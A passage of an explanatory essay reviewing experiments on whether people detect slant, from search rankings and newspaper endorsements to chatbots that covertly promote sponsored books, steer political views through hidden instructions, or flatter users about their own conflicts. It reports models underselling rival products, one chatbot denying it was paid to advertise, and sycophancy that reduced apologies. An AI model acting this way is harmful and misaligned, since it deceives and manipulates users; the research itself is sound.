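Their opinion of CNN didn't improve, and most of them went back to Fox. Lempinen reports that two months later their opinions had largely returned to where they started, although Yale Alumni Magazine describes the later data as inconclusive.

Getting people to see what Fox didn't cover was also expensive. The researchers offered each person money to watch CNN, which came to roughly $350 at the average of 5.8 hours a week. Anyone with a television could have watched it for free, but these households had hardly done so before.

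### Search rankings and votes

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on ranking in 2015. Epstein (2023) reprints them in *America's Digital Shield*, as part of written testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of two candidates, said who they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on an imitation of Google. They then said again who they would vote for.

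Everyone had access to the same 30 results, spread over five pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the results favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw those favouring Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixed order. The experiment used these two candidates, from the 2010 Australian election, because Americans would know little about them.

In the first experiment the slant was blatant. In the second, Epstein and Robertson disguised it by moving one result for the other candidate up to fourth place on the first page. In the third they put it in third place, and they used this version again in a much larger online experiment. The table combines the two groups that saw slanted rankings:

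| Experiment | People who saw a slanted ranking | Chose the favoured candidate before searching | Chose the favoured candidate after searching | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 68 | 46% | 68% | 25% |
| Opposing result in 4th place | 68 | 44% | 72% | 15% |
| Opposing result in 3rd place | 68 | 44% | 60% | 0% |
| Opposing result in 3rd place, online | 1,400 | 50% | 69% | 8.6% |

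Epstein and Robertson report the relative increase in the favoured candidate's support, which gives larger figures than the change in percentage points. In the online experiment, support rose from 701 people to 961, an increase of 37.1%, or about 19 percentage points. That is still a big change after an average of about five minutes on the imitation search engine.

A single opposing result near the top made the slant much harder to notice, even though the other five results on the page favoured the same candidate. Readers who see one opposing view early may take it as a sign that the list is fair.

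The reported share who noticed is probably too low, though. Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, then looked for signs of awareness in their written comments. They avoided the word "biased" so as not to suggest the idea, but a person who saw the slant and wasn't bothered by it counted as unaware.

Noticing the slant didn't seem to protect people. In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed it and by 36.3% among those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even strengthen the effect, because people trust rankings so much that they read a slanted one as confirmation that the top candidate is better. The evidence for a stronger effect is weak, because only 120 people noticed the slant. The 95% confidence interval for their increase runs from 32.4% to 57.6%,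 so the two groups may have shifted equally.

Prior knowledge helped, as support rose by only 19.3% among people who said they knew the candidates well, compared with 38.7% among those who knew little about them. An obscure foreign election is close to a worst case because participants knew almost nothing they could check the search results against. Epstein and Robertson therefore repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. In his testimony, Epstein says 99.5% of them showed no awareness of the slant.

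### Does the order itself change minds?

Several later experiments have found the same effect, but Epstein helped run some of the most prominent. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a shift of 39.0% in a replication that was part of three experiments with 3,600 people. Epstein's later *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* extended the method to non-political topics.

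Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) report in *This Is Not What We Ordered* that other teams have found that rankings influence opinions on vaccination and medical treatment. Their own experiment, whose main hypotheses and analysis they had registered in advance, came out differently. They analysed answers from 364 people with mild opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw ten search results, five on each side. The most slanted version put all five results for one side first, and the least slanted mixed the two sides.

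Opinions changed by about the same amount regardless of the order people saw. Participants also rated the results as equally diverse in all three versions. Draws and colleagues conclude that order alone probably has little effect, and that people instead adopt the majority view among the pages they read.

However, their main test was poorly suited to finding a push in one direction, because it ignored the direction in which people moved. Without a slanted ranking, one person might move up a point on the opinion scale and another down a point. If a slanted ranking pushes both up by a point, the first moves up two points and the second doesn't move. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so the test would not detect the push.

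When Draws and colleagues did look at direction, they found some sign of an effect. In the most slanted version, people who saw supporting results first moved an average of 0.50 points towards support, while those who saw opposing results first moved an average of 0.17 points away from it. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it fits what people read. When supporting results came first, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive, compared with 32% when opposing results came first.

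The diversity ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem that people failed to notice the slant. All the lists contained five results on each side, so people who rated them equally diverse were right about the list as a whole. They may not have noticed that they had read more from one side than the other.

The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile if a low rank matters mainly because people don't read that far down. Draws and colleagues put all ten results on one page, where participants could at least skim every title. Epstein and Robertson put most of the opposing material several pages into the results, and participants spent most of their time on the first page.

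### Not knowing that anything is missing

Searchers can at least see that there are more pages of results, but a social media feed gives less indication that anything has been held back. Eslami and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% didn't know an algorithm was choosing which of their friends' posts to show them. When the researchers showed them the posts the algorithm had hidden, many were surprised and some were angry.

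Some of them had noticed that certain friends had gone quiet, but wrongly concluded that those friends had chosen to exclude them, when the software was responsible. The study was small and is more than ten years old, and people have since heard much more about algorithms. But people who know that their feed is filtered still can't tell from that which posts are missing.

### Newspaper endorsements, where readers did allow for slant

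American newspapers traditionally endorse a candidate for president, and many of them lean towards one party. Chiang and Knight (2011) found that these endorsements changed how people intended to vote, but that surprising endorsements had more influence than predictable ones. A left-leaning paper that endorsed the Democrat moved fewer voters than a neutral or right-leaning paper that did the same, and the same pattern held for endorsements of Republicans.

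A sensible reader should give more weight to an endorsement that goes against a paper's slant. Suppose a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat in 95% of the elections where the Democrat is the better candidate and in 80% of those where the Republican is better, and endorses the Republican in the rest. If a reader starts out thinking that either candidate is equally likely to be better, an endorsement of the Democrat raises the probability that the Democrat is better only to 54%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54. An endorsement of the Republican raises the probability that the Republican is better to 80%, since 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80.

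Some of the difference might arise because a left-leaning newspaper's readers mostly support the Democrat already, which leaves fewer of them to persuade. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever they read.

These readers had two advantages that most people in the other studies lacked. First, the paper had built a reputation over many elections, so they could roughly predict whom it would endorse regardless of the candidates' merits. Second, they had access to rival papers. If one paper endorsed the Democrat and another the Republican, readers could see that the choice was disputable and find arguments in one that the other had omitted.

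Knowing a source's reputation may not be enough to correct for what it omits. Enke's participants knew exactly how their source selected numbers, which is more informative than any reputation, and most of them still got the correction wrong. Discounting an endorsement is easier because the reader can see it and only has to give it less weight. To correct for an omission, a reader has to think of what is missing and estimate what it would have shown. Rival sources are especially useful here because they supply the missing facts.

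A new AI assistant has little track record for users to judge it by, and its developer can change its behaviour without their knowledge. Users can put the same question to a second assistant, which takes little effort. But this helps only if the second assistant doesn't leave out the same things, and a user who thinks the first answer is complete has no particular reason to ask again.

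## Do people notice when a chatbot is steering them towards a product?

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began on 9 February, according to TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out*. By October it was testing more ads, including display ads (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*). Only people on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan may see ads. Each ad appears below a response and includes the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description and an image, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads are "always clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated from the organic answer". It also says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter what the model writes.

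An ad of this kind is much like a paid search result. People may overlook or misunderstand the label, but the ad is at least a separate item on the page that they can recognize. The experiments in this section mostly test promotion written into the answer itself, where the same sentences answer the question and promote the product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads don't work like this, so the results aren't evidence about those ads.

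Keeping ads out of a chatbot's answers depends on company policy, because many models will promote products if they have a reason to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* describes tests in which a company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most models put the company first in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 disrupted purchases by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time.

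### Choosing an ebook with a chatbot's help

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University tested whether people notice this kind of promotion in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A computer randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as "sponsored", so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

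One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). It showed them five books at a time, including one sponsored book:

- In the placement group, the sponsored book came first, but every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
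- In the persuasion group, the model wrote its own description of each book and tried to talk people into choosing the sponsored one.
- In the labelled group, the model did the same, but the researchers warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked these "Sponsored".
- In the subtle group, the model tried to persuade people without their noticing.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books that the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour.

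| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of marked books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

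Talking to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The five models didn't differ significantly in any group.

Detection accuracy is an average over everyone in a group. People who reported no bias scored zero, and the others scored the percentage of their marked books that were sponsored. A low average can therefore mean that few people suspected bias, or that those who did marked the wrong books. In the persuasion group, the average was low almost entirely because few people suspected bias. Only 22.3% reported it, but on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored, which gives a detection accuracy of 17.9% (22.3% × 80.1%).

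Some people would probably report bias in an honest chatbot too. The experiment had no group without promotion, but the placement group comes close, because its chatbot described all the books neutrally. If we treat that group's 10.7% as the false alarm rate, d′ is roughly 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for subtle persuasion. The value for open persuasion is about the same as for paid articles in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment. If some of the 10.7% correctly noticed that sponsored books came first, the true false alarm rate is lower and d′ is higher. With a false alarm rate of 5%, for example, d′ for open persuasion would be about 0.9.

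### Why so few people suspected anything

Someone who asks a chatbot for a book recommendation wants it to favor some books over others. When it praises one, the user can't easily tell whether the book suits them or someone paid for the praise. Some participants may well have noticed the praise and taken it as a sign of a good match, and so would have answered "no" when asked about bias.

The models' sales techniques also made the bias hard to see. Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques in each conversation and checked which ones went with a sponsored choice. The models gave nearly every sponsored book glowing praise, so the analysis couldn't show whether the praise mattered. Whether people chose a sponsored book depended more on how the models treated the other books. If a model attached caveats to all the other books and none to the sponsored one, the person was about 21 percentage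 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it had treated them alike. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the other books went with an increase of about 19 points, and tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes went with an increase of about 12.

These are associations, because the models chose their techniques during each conversation. When the sponsored book suited someone, the model may have had more reason to criticize the others, and that person might have chosen the sponsored book anyway. But if underselling does work, it is hard for users to catch. A warning that a novel starts slowly seems honest, and a dull description makes the book itself seem dull. To recognize the slant, the user would have to know how the model would have described the same book if it hadn't been promoting another. Outright false claims would be easier to check, but the models rarely made any.

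Open persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points compared with placement, but only 22.3% of the group reported bias. Even if the chatbot swayed everyone who reported bias, at least 12% of the group (34.4 − 22.3) were swayed and reported nothing. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since the chatbot is unlikely to have swayed everyone who noticed the bias.

However, hiding the persuasion also made it less effective. Compared with placement, the subtle version raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points instead of 34.4, and reports of bias by 4.0 points instead of 11.7. The influence fell by about 60% and the extra suspicion by about 66%, so the models seem to have drawn less suspicion largely because they influenced people less. This is a modest point in favour of user oversight, because a company that wants to avoid suspicion may have to give up much of its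 influence. The estimate is rough, as the 4-point rise in suspicion could be due to chance.

### What the label and warning did

The label and warning reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so the difference could be due to chance, but a useful benefit is still possible. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labelled and subtle groups two weeks after the others, which makes comparisons between the earlier and later groups slightly less reliable.

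The 35.1% detection accuracy probably understates how many people in this group knew that the chatbot was promoting books. The researchers had told them so in advance and labeled the promoted books, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some surely missed the label. Others may have seen it but felt that a disclosed ad isn't "bias", or that the chatbot's advice was fair despite the payment.

Some evidence suggests that the label did not fully inform people. Participants chose whether to keep their book or swap it for a dollar, then chose again after the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled group, almost exactly as much as in the other two persuasion groups. If the label and warning had already fully informed people, the drop should have been smaller in the labelled group.

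### How much the ebook result can support

Little was at stake in this experiment. About 64% of participants preferred the dollar to their chosen book, though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People who care that little about a book have little reason to study how a chatbot described it. They might be more careful when choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment.

The same numbers weaken Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had created genuine conviction. They infer this from the fact that people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as the others did. They may be right, but we'd also expect similar rates if most people in every group didn't much mind which book they got.

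The models nearly tripled the share of people choosing a sponsored book compared with the search page, but this is less impressive given how little effect the search page had. With search, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, against 20% expected by chance. The page was probably a weak form of advertising, because it promoted books at random from among the results, whereas real search ads compete for particular search terms. People also can't easily be blamed for failing to notice promotion that had little or no effect on them.

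The study took participants about 11 minutes, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Ordinary users can check reviews, and over many conversations they might notice that the same publisher keeps coming up. They might also come to trust the assistant more and check less, and a single session can't show which would happen.

### Noticing a brand without recognizing an ad

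*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looked at promotion in a wider range of tasks. The researchers told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then had them use it for about half an hour to write stories, make meal plans, draft cover letters and do whatever else they liked. About a third saw no ads. For the rest, the chatbot worked products into its answers whenever they were even remotely relevant, and half of them also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each response that contained an ad. Some people in each group used GPT-3.5 and others GPT-4o.

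Between 67% and 88% of the people shown ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant had seen the education companies Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned but "never felt it was sponsored", and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers seem more credible. These people noticed the cue, which is the first step towards reporting it, but didn't understand what it meant.

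Of the people whose chatbot showed the "Sponsored" link, 49% didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Tang and colleagues say in their introduction that this 49% noticed no ads at all, but their detailed results concern the link, so some of these people may have recognized the advertising from the text.

People using GPT-4o rated the chatbot highest for credibility and helpfulness when it included unlabelled ads, above the version with no ads. People using GPT-3.5, which inserted products more clumsily, did not. Each group had only about 30 people, so the unlabelled version's lead over the ad-free one may not be real, but the unlabelled ads didn't noticeably lower people's opinion of GPT-4o.

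Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, found that when people compared answers that differed only in where an ad appeared, they tended to prefer those in which the ad was harder to see. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted towards ads at the end of the answer, roughly where ChatGPT shows them. The study measured what people liked, not whether they recognized the ads. Still, a company that adjusted its assistant to please users could end up with less noticeable ads without anyone intending to hide them.

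The ads in Tang's study were most obvious when they interfered with the task. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and found a sentence in it about using Canva, a design program, to make classroom materials. Participants often objected to product mentions in writing tasks, where they had no use for the products, but some found similar suggestions useful in advice about cleaning a bathroom. A promotion that fits the request is therefore probably harder to recognize, and advertisers already have commercial reasons to want a close fit.

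Many of the people who became suspicious (about 18) asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, far more than clicked on the label. One of them reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told "no". A chatbot that promotes products covertly can't be trusted to answer that question truthfully.

### When people know that the chatbot serves a seller

People did much better in an earlier experiment with GPT-4, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, after talking to a chatbot for up to ten minutes. The chatbot favoured one novel for a random half of participants and the other for the rest. Despite the paper's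 title, 61% of participants noticed that the chatbot was trying to influence them.

The conditions made steering easier to notice, because the researchers had told participants that the chatbot acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Participants also earned £2 if they correctly answered both whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and in which direction. Someone who had noticed nothing might sensibly have said that it had tried. The experiment can't show how many participants would have said the same of a chatbot that didn't steer, because every participant met one that did.

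Lucky guesses can't account for most of the 61%, however, because 96.3% of the people who said yes also named the right book. If those who didn't know the direction guessed at random between the two books, then about 93% of the people who said yes must have known it, or 57% of all participants. The steering was also fairly easy to notice, because the chatbot had only two books to talk about and mentioned the favoured novel nearly twice as often when it was steering people towards it.

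Werner's participants knew whom the chatbot worked for, had a financial stake in the answer and could compare how it talked about the same two books for several minutes. Salvi's had none of these advantages, apart from the warning in the labelled group. The difference between 61% here and 22% in the ebook experiment therefore doesn't mean that people got worse at noticing or that newer models' steering is harder to notice. A typical user's situation is closer to that of Salvi's unwarned participants.

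Noticing the steering also gave limited protection. A novel's share of the choices was about 36 percentage points higher when the chatbot favoured it than when the chatbot favoured its rival, and the effect was somewhat smaller but still clear among people who noticed the steering. Werner and colleagues had told the chatbot not to lie, so these people may have thought its arguments were good despite its lean. The choice was also hypothetical, and nobody stood to lose anything by going along with the chatbot. But the chatbot's preference gave no information about which novel people would enjoy. If those who noticed the steering had fully discounted that preference, its direction should have made no difference to what they chose.

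### Seeing a neutral answer next to the manipulative one

The highest recognition rates come from an interview study. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 short scenarios in which a user asks a chatbot for something. Each scenario had a manipulative reply and a neutral one, in random order. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one of them was manipulative.

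In the product promotion scenario, a user asks what colour of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colours, but one also lists night lights with their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 (91%) recognized the promotion. Only 17 (50%) recognized excessive flattery, and 19 (56%) recognized a needlessly long reply. Participants often saw the praise as ordinary politeness and the length as thoroughness.

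Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of the 374 comparisons (82.9%), but also that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of the 11 types (68%). When a participant found neither reply manipulative, the interviewer explained the type of manipulation before continuing, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after hearing the explanation. The results for flattery are consistent with this, since 17 people recognized it by one count and 25 by another. If the higher figure does include those people, 68% is the better estimate of what participants noticed without help.

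Even 68% is far above the 22.3% who reported bias in the ebook experiment, and the neutral reply probably explains much of the difference. It showed participants that an answer could be complete without the products, so they could see that the chatbot had added them for some other reason. One participant at first found a chatbot's praise for someone who had stopped taking their medication "heart-warming", but felt "deceived by the first answer" after the more responsible reply showed what it should have contained.

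The night lights were also an easy case because the user hadn't asked for any products. In the ebook experiment, everyone had asked for a recommendation, so getting one wasn't odd. The interviewer's question also helped, because it raised the possibility of manipulation before participants judged each pair. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, and many studied computing or related subjects. They may have been better than most people at spotting manipulation, although their self-rated understanding of AI showed no clear link with how much they recognized.

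The neutral reply also made the slanted one easier to reject, because it gave people something better to choose. Of the 31 who recognized the product promotion, only one preferred the reply that contained it. Werner's participants could notice that the chatbot favoured one novel, but noticing this didn't give them an unbiased description of either.

Ordinary users seldom see two answers side by side, but they can roughly compare an answer with what they remember of other chatbots. Nearly all of Tang's participants had used ChatGPT before it carried ads, and some recognized the ads in the study because other chatbots they knew didn't behave that way. If the popular assistants all worked products into their answers, experienced users could still remember answers without them, but new users would have no reason to find the practice strange.

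## Do people notice political slant and flattery in a chatbot?

A chatbot has to mention a book to promote it, but it may be able to promote a political view just by stressing some arguments more than others. Users who hold the opposite view may at least object. Users have less reason to object to flattery, because it is what they would like to hear.

### Eight weeks of hidden political arguments

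The most realistic of these experiments took place in August and September 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), but only in a sentence or two and only when the subject came up naturally.

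At the end, participants rated how biased the chatbot felt and how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction gave slightly higher ratings than those with the ordinary version, by 0.12 standard deviations for bias and 0.13 for persuasion. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the hidden-instruction group would rate the chatbot as more biased than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 53% of the time. Velez and colleagues added these questions late and treat the results as exploratory. They report average ratings but not the share of people who noticed.

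There was very little slant to notice, though. The average person in the steered group had about 65 conversations, and the chatbot argued its side in only 1.2 of them. About half of those who took the final survey had never seen such an argument. If all the extra suspicion came from the other half, their bias ratings rose by about 0.24 standard deviations (0.12/0.51), which is a fair amount given that they saw only a few slanted sentences over eight weeks.

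Participants also had two clues that ordinary users lack. The consent form mentioned that they might see persuasive material, and weekly surveys asked everyone about basic income. A participant whose chatbot brought up basic income could easily have connected it to the study.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and people rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a control group rated a chat about autumn. Open persuasion was roughly ten times as influential and ten times as noticeable, though these ratios are imprecise because the effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero and a chat about autumn can hardly seem biased. But the ebook experiment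 showed a similar trade-off between influence and suspicion.

Hidden steering works better when people discuss the relevant subject at length. Earlier in the same project, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with an instruction to be balanced. This was five times the effect of the basic income arguments. The effect on views of basic income was probably small largely because the subject seldom came up.

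People in the steered group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did. They also sent about as many messages, but the researchers were paying everyone to have ten conversations a week. The steered group was slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. That might worry a company, but losing customers wouldn't show it what was wrong with the answers.

### Asking people whether a chatbot is biased

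In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans whether a chatbot was biased. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, a much older model than current ones, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed two obscure political topics with it, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. They also played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after getting the chatbot's feedback.

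The slanted chatbots influenced people in both tasks. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On the obscure topics, opinions moved significantly towards the chatbot's side in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. In some of the other three, people may already have agreed too strongly to move much further.

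Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a slanted chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased, though they didn't have to say which way it leaned. How well people detected the slant depends on how many said the same about the neutral chatbot. If 20% did, d′ would be about 0.94, but if 40% did, it would be only 0.35.

The slant was hard to spot because the chatbots differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative one talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked more about fairness and vulnerable residents. A mayor could reasonably care about all of these, and someone who heard only one set of arguments had to think of the others on their own. Also, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so getting one wouldn't have seemed suspicious.

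People who recognized the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues say to treat this result cautiously, because they couldn't assign recognition at random and the test had low statistical power. Each combination of party and slanted chatbot had only about 25 people who recognized the bias and 22 who didn't. Comparing groups that small would usually miss a difference of half a standard deviation, so recognition could have protected people a good deal without producing a detectable difference.

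The lack of random assignment could also hide a benefit of recognizing the bias. Some conversations were probably more one-sided than others, which may have made them both more persuasive and easier to recognize as biased. People who recognized the bias would then have faced stronger persuasion than the others, so moving by the same amount would mean they had resisted some of it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a later randomized experiment, found that warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive.

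### Slant that agrees with the user

In an earlier experiment, whether people noticed an assistant's slant depended on whether they agreed with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had secretly been set to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help.

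The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Thirty percent of people said no when the assistant had contradicted their own opinion, compared with 10 percent when it had agreed with them.

Both figures may be too low, because the question combined two things, and a person who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer. The gap between the figures may be too large, because participants reported their original opinions only after the task. Some people the assistant persuaded may have wrongly remembered agreeing with it all along, and they would be unlikely to call it unbalanced. Still, a threefold difference is hard to attribute entirely to faulty memory, and the hostile media effect would lead us to expect such a difference.

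A chatbot's disagreement can only serve as a warning if people notice it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers asked people right after a conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but people were less likely to when it had disagreed, especially if it was supposed to be on their political side. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement less obvious.

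### What 10,000 Americans saw when they compared answers

The best evidence that people can see slant in their own side's favour comes from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). People compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). They said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then in which direction (Grimmer, in Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

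On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the team repeated the study in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models.

Democrats could easily have treated left-leaning answers as neutral, so their agreement that the answers leaned left suggests they were responding to the text. They didn't know whose model they were reading, so they couldn't have been reacting to a company's reputation.

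Having a second answer to compare probably helped. When asked about the death penalty, one model argued for abolishing it and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A reader who sees those points in another answer can tell they are missing here. The researchers had also asked about bias, so the study can't show how many people would notice any slant while using a chatbot for themselves.

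A clear average also doesn't mean that each person was good at recognizing slant. The study collected 180,126 evaluations, or about 7,500 per model. Suppose 55% of a model's 7,500 evaluations called it left-leaning and 45% called it right-leaning. Chance would typically shift the 55% by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the lean would be clear even though individuals did little better than guessing. A large panel is therefore a promising way to check an assistant for slant, but its average is much weaker evidence of whether one user would notice it.

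The ratings also measure perceived slant, which may differ from actual slant. Most of the questions were about values and had no agreed neutral answer to check the ratings against. Hall told Harrison that the answers people consider neutral may not be the factually correct ones. A developer who adjusted a model until nobody complained could end up with one that hedges on questions where the evidence is clear.

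Members of both parties and independents rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side. This suggests that an assistant can't always win people over by echoing their politics. But liking an answer may also make people more likely to call it unslanted.

### Flattery about people's own quarrels

People seem to like agreement much more when the question is whether they themselves behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on this with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users.

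In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. For some, hidden instructions told the model to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. For the others, the instructions told it to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, in points on roughly seven-point scales, after the flattering version than after the critical one:

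| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

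The flattering response also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received it, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received the critical response.

The experiments had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of each difference comes from flattery rather than criticism. People may have trusted the flattering chatbot more partly because the other one criticised them. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to think well of themselves. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement, at least if we accept Reddit's verdicts.

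People who rate a flattering chatbot highly may have recognized the flattery and enjoyed it anyway, so their written descriptions of the chatbot are more direct evidence of whether they noticed. Cheng and colleagues (2026) say participants "frequently" described flattering models as objective, fair or honest. That is too strong, because in an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), only 7% of people mentioned objectivity or lack of bias without being asked after using the flattering chatbot, and 8% did after using the critical one. Still, if many people had recognized the flattery, we might expect them to call the flattering chatbot objective less often than the critical one, and the difference was not significant.

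In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers did ask people how objective the adviser was. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the idea that suspicion protects people, but people may also have called the adviser objective because they had accepted its pleasing verdict.

In the same experiment, some people believed a human had written the reply and others believed an AI had. People trusted the AI less than the human, but its flattery affected their judgement about as much. People can evidently distrust AI in general without suspecting a particular answer.

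### Why flattery arouses so little suspicion

People are more likely to question an answer when it conflicts with what they believe. A Democrat who hears a chatbot praise a Republican policy may wonder whether it is biased, then look for the arguments it left out. If the chatbot tells them they handled a quarrel well, nothing seems wrong, so they have no reason to look for what it left out. This probably explains much of why the share of people who noticed slant in Jakesch's experiment fell from 30% to 10% when the assistant agreed with them.

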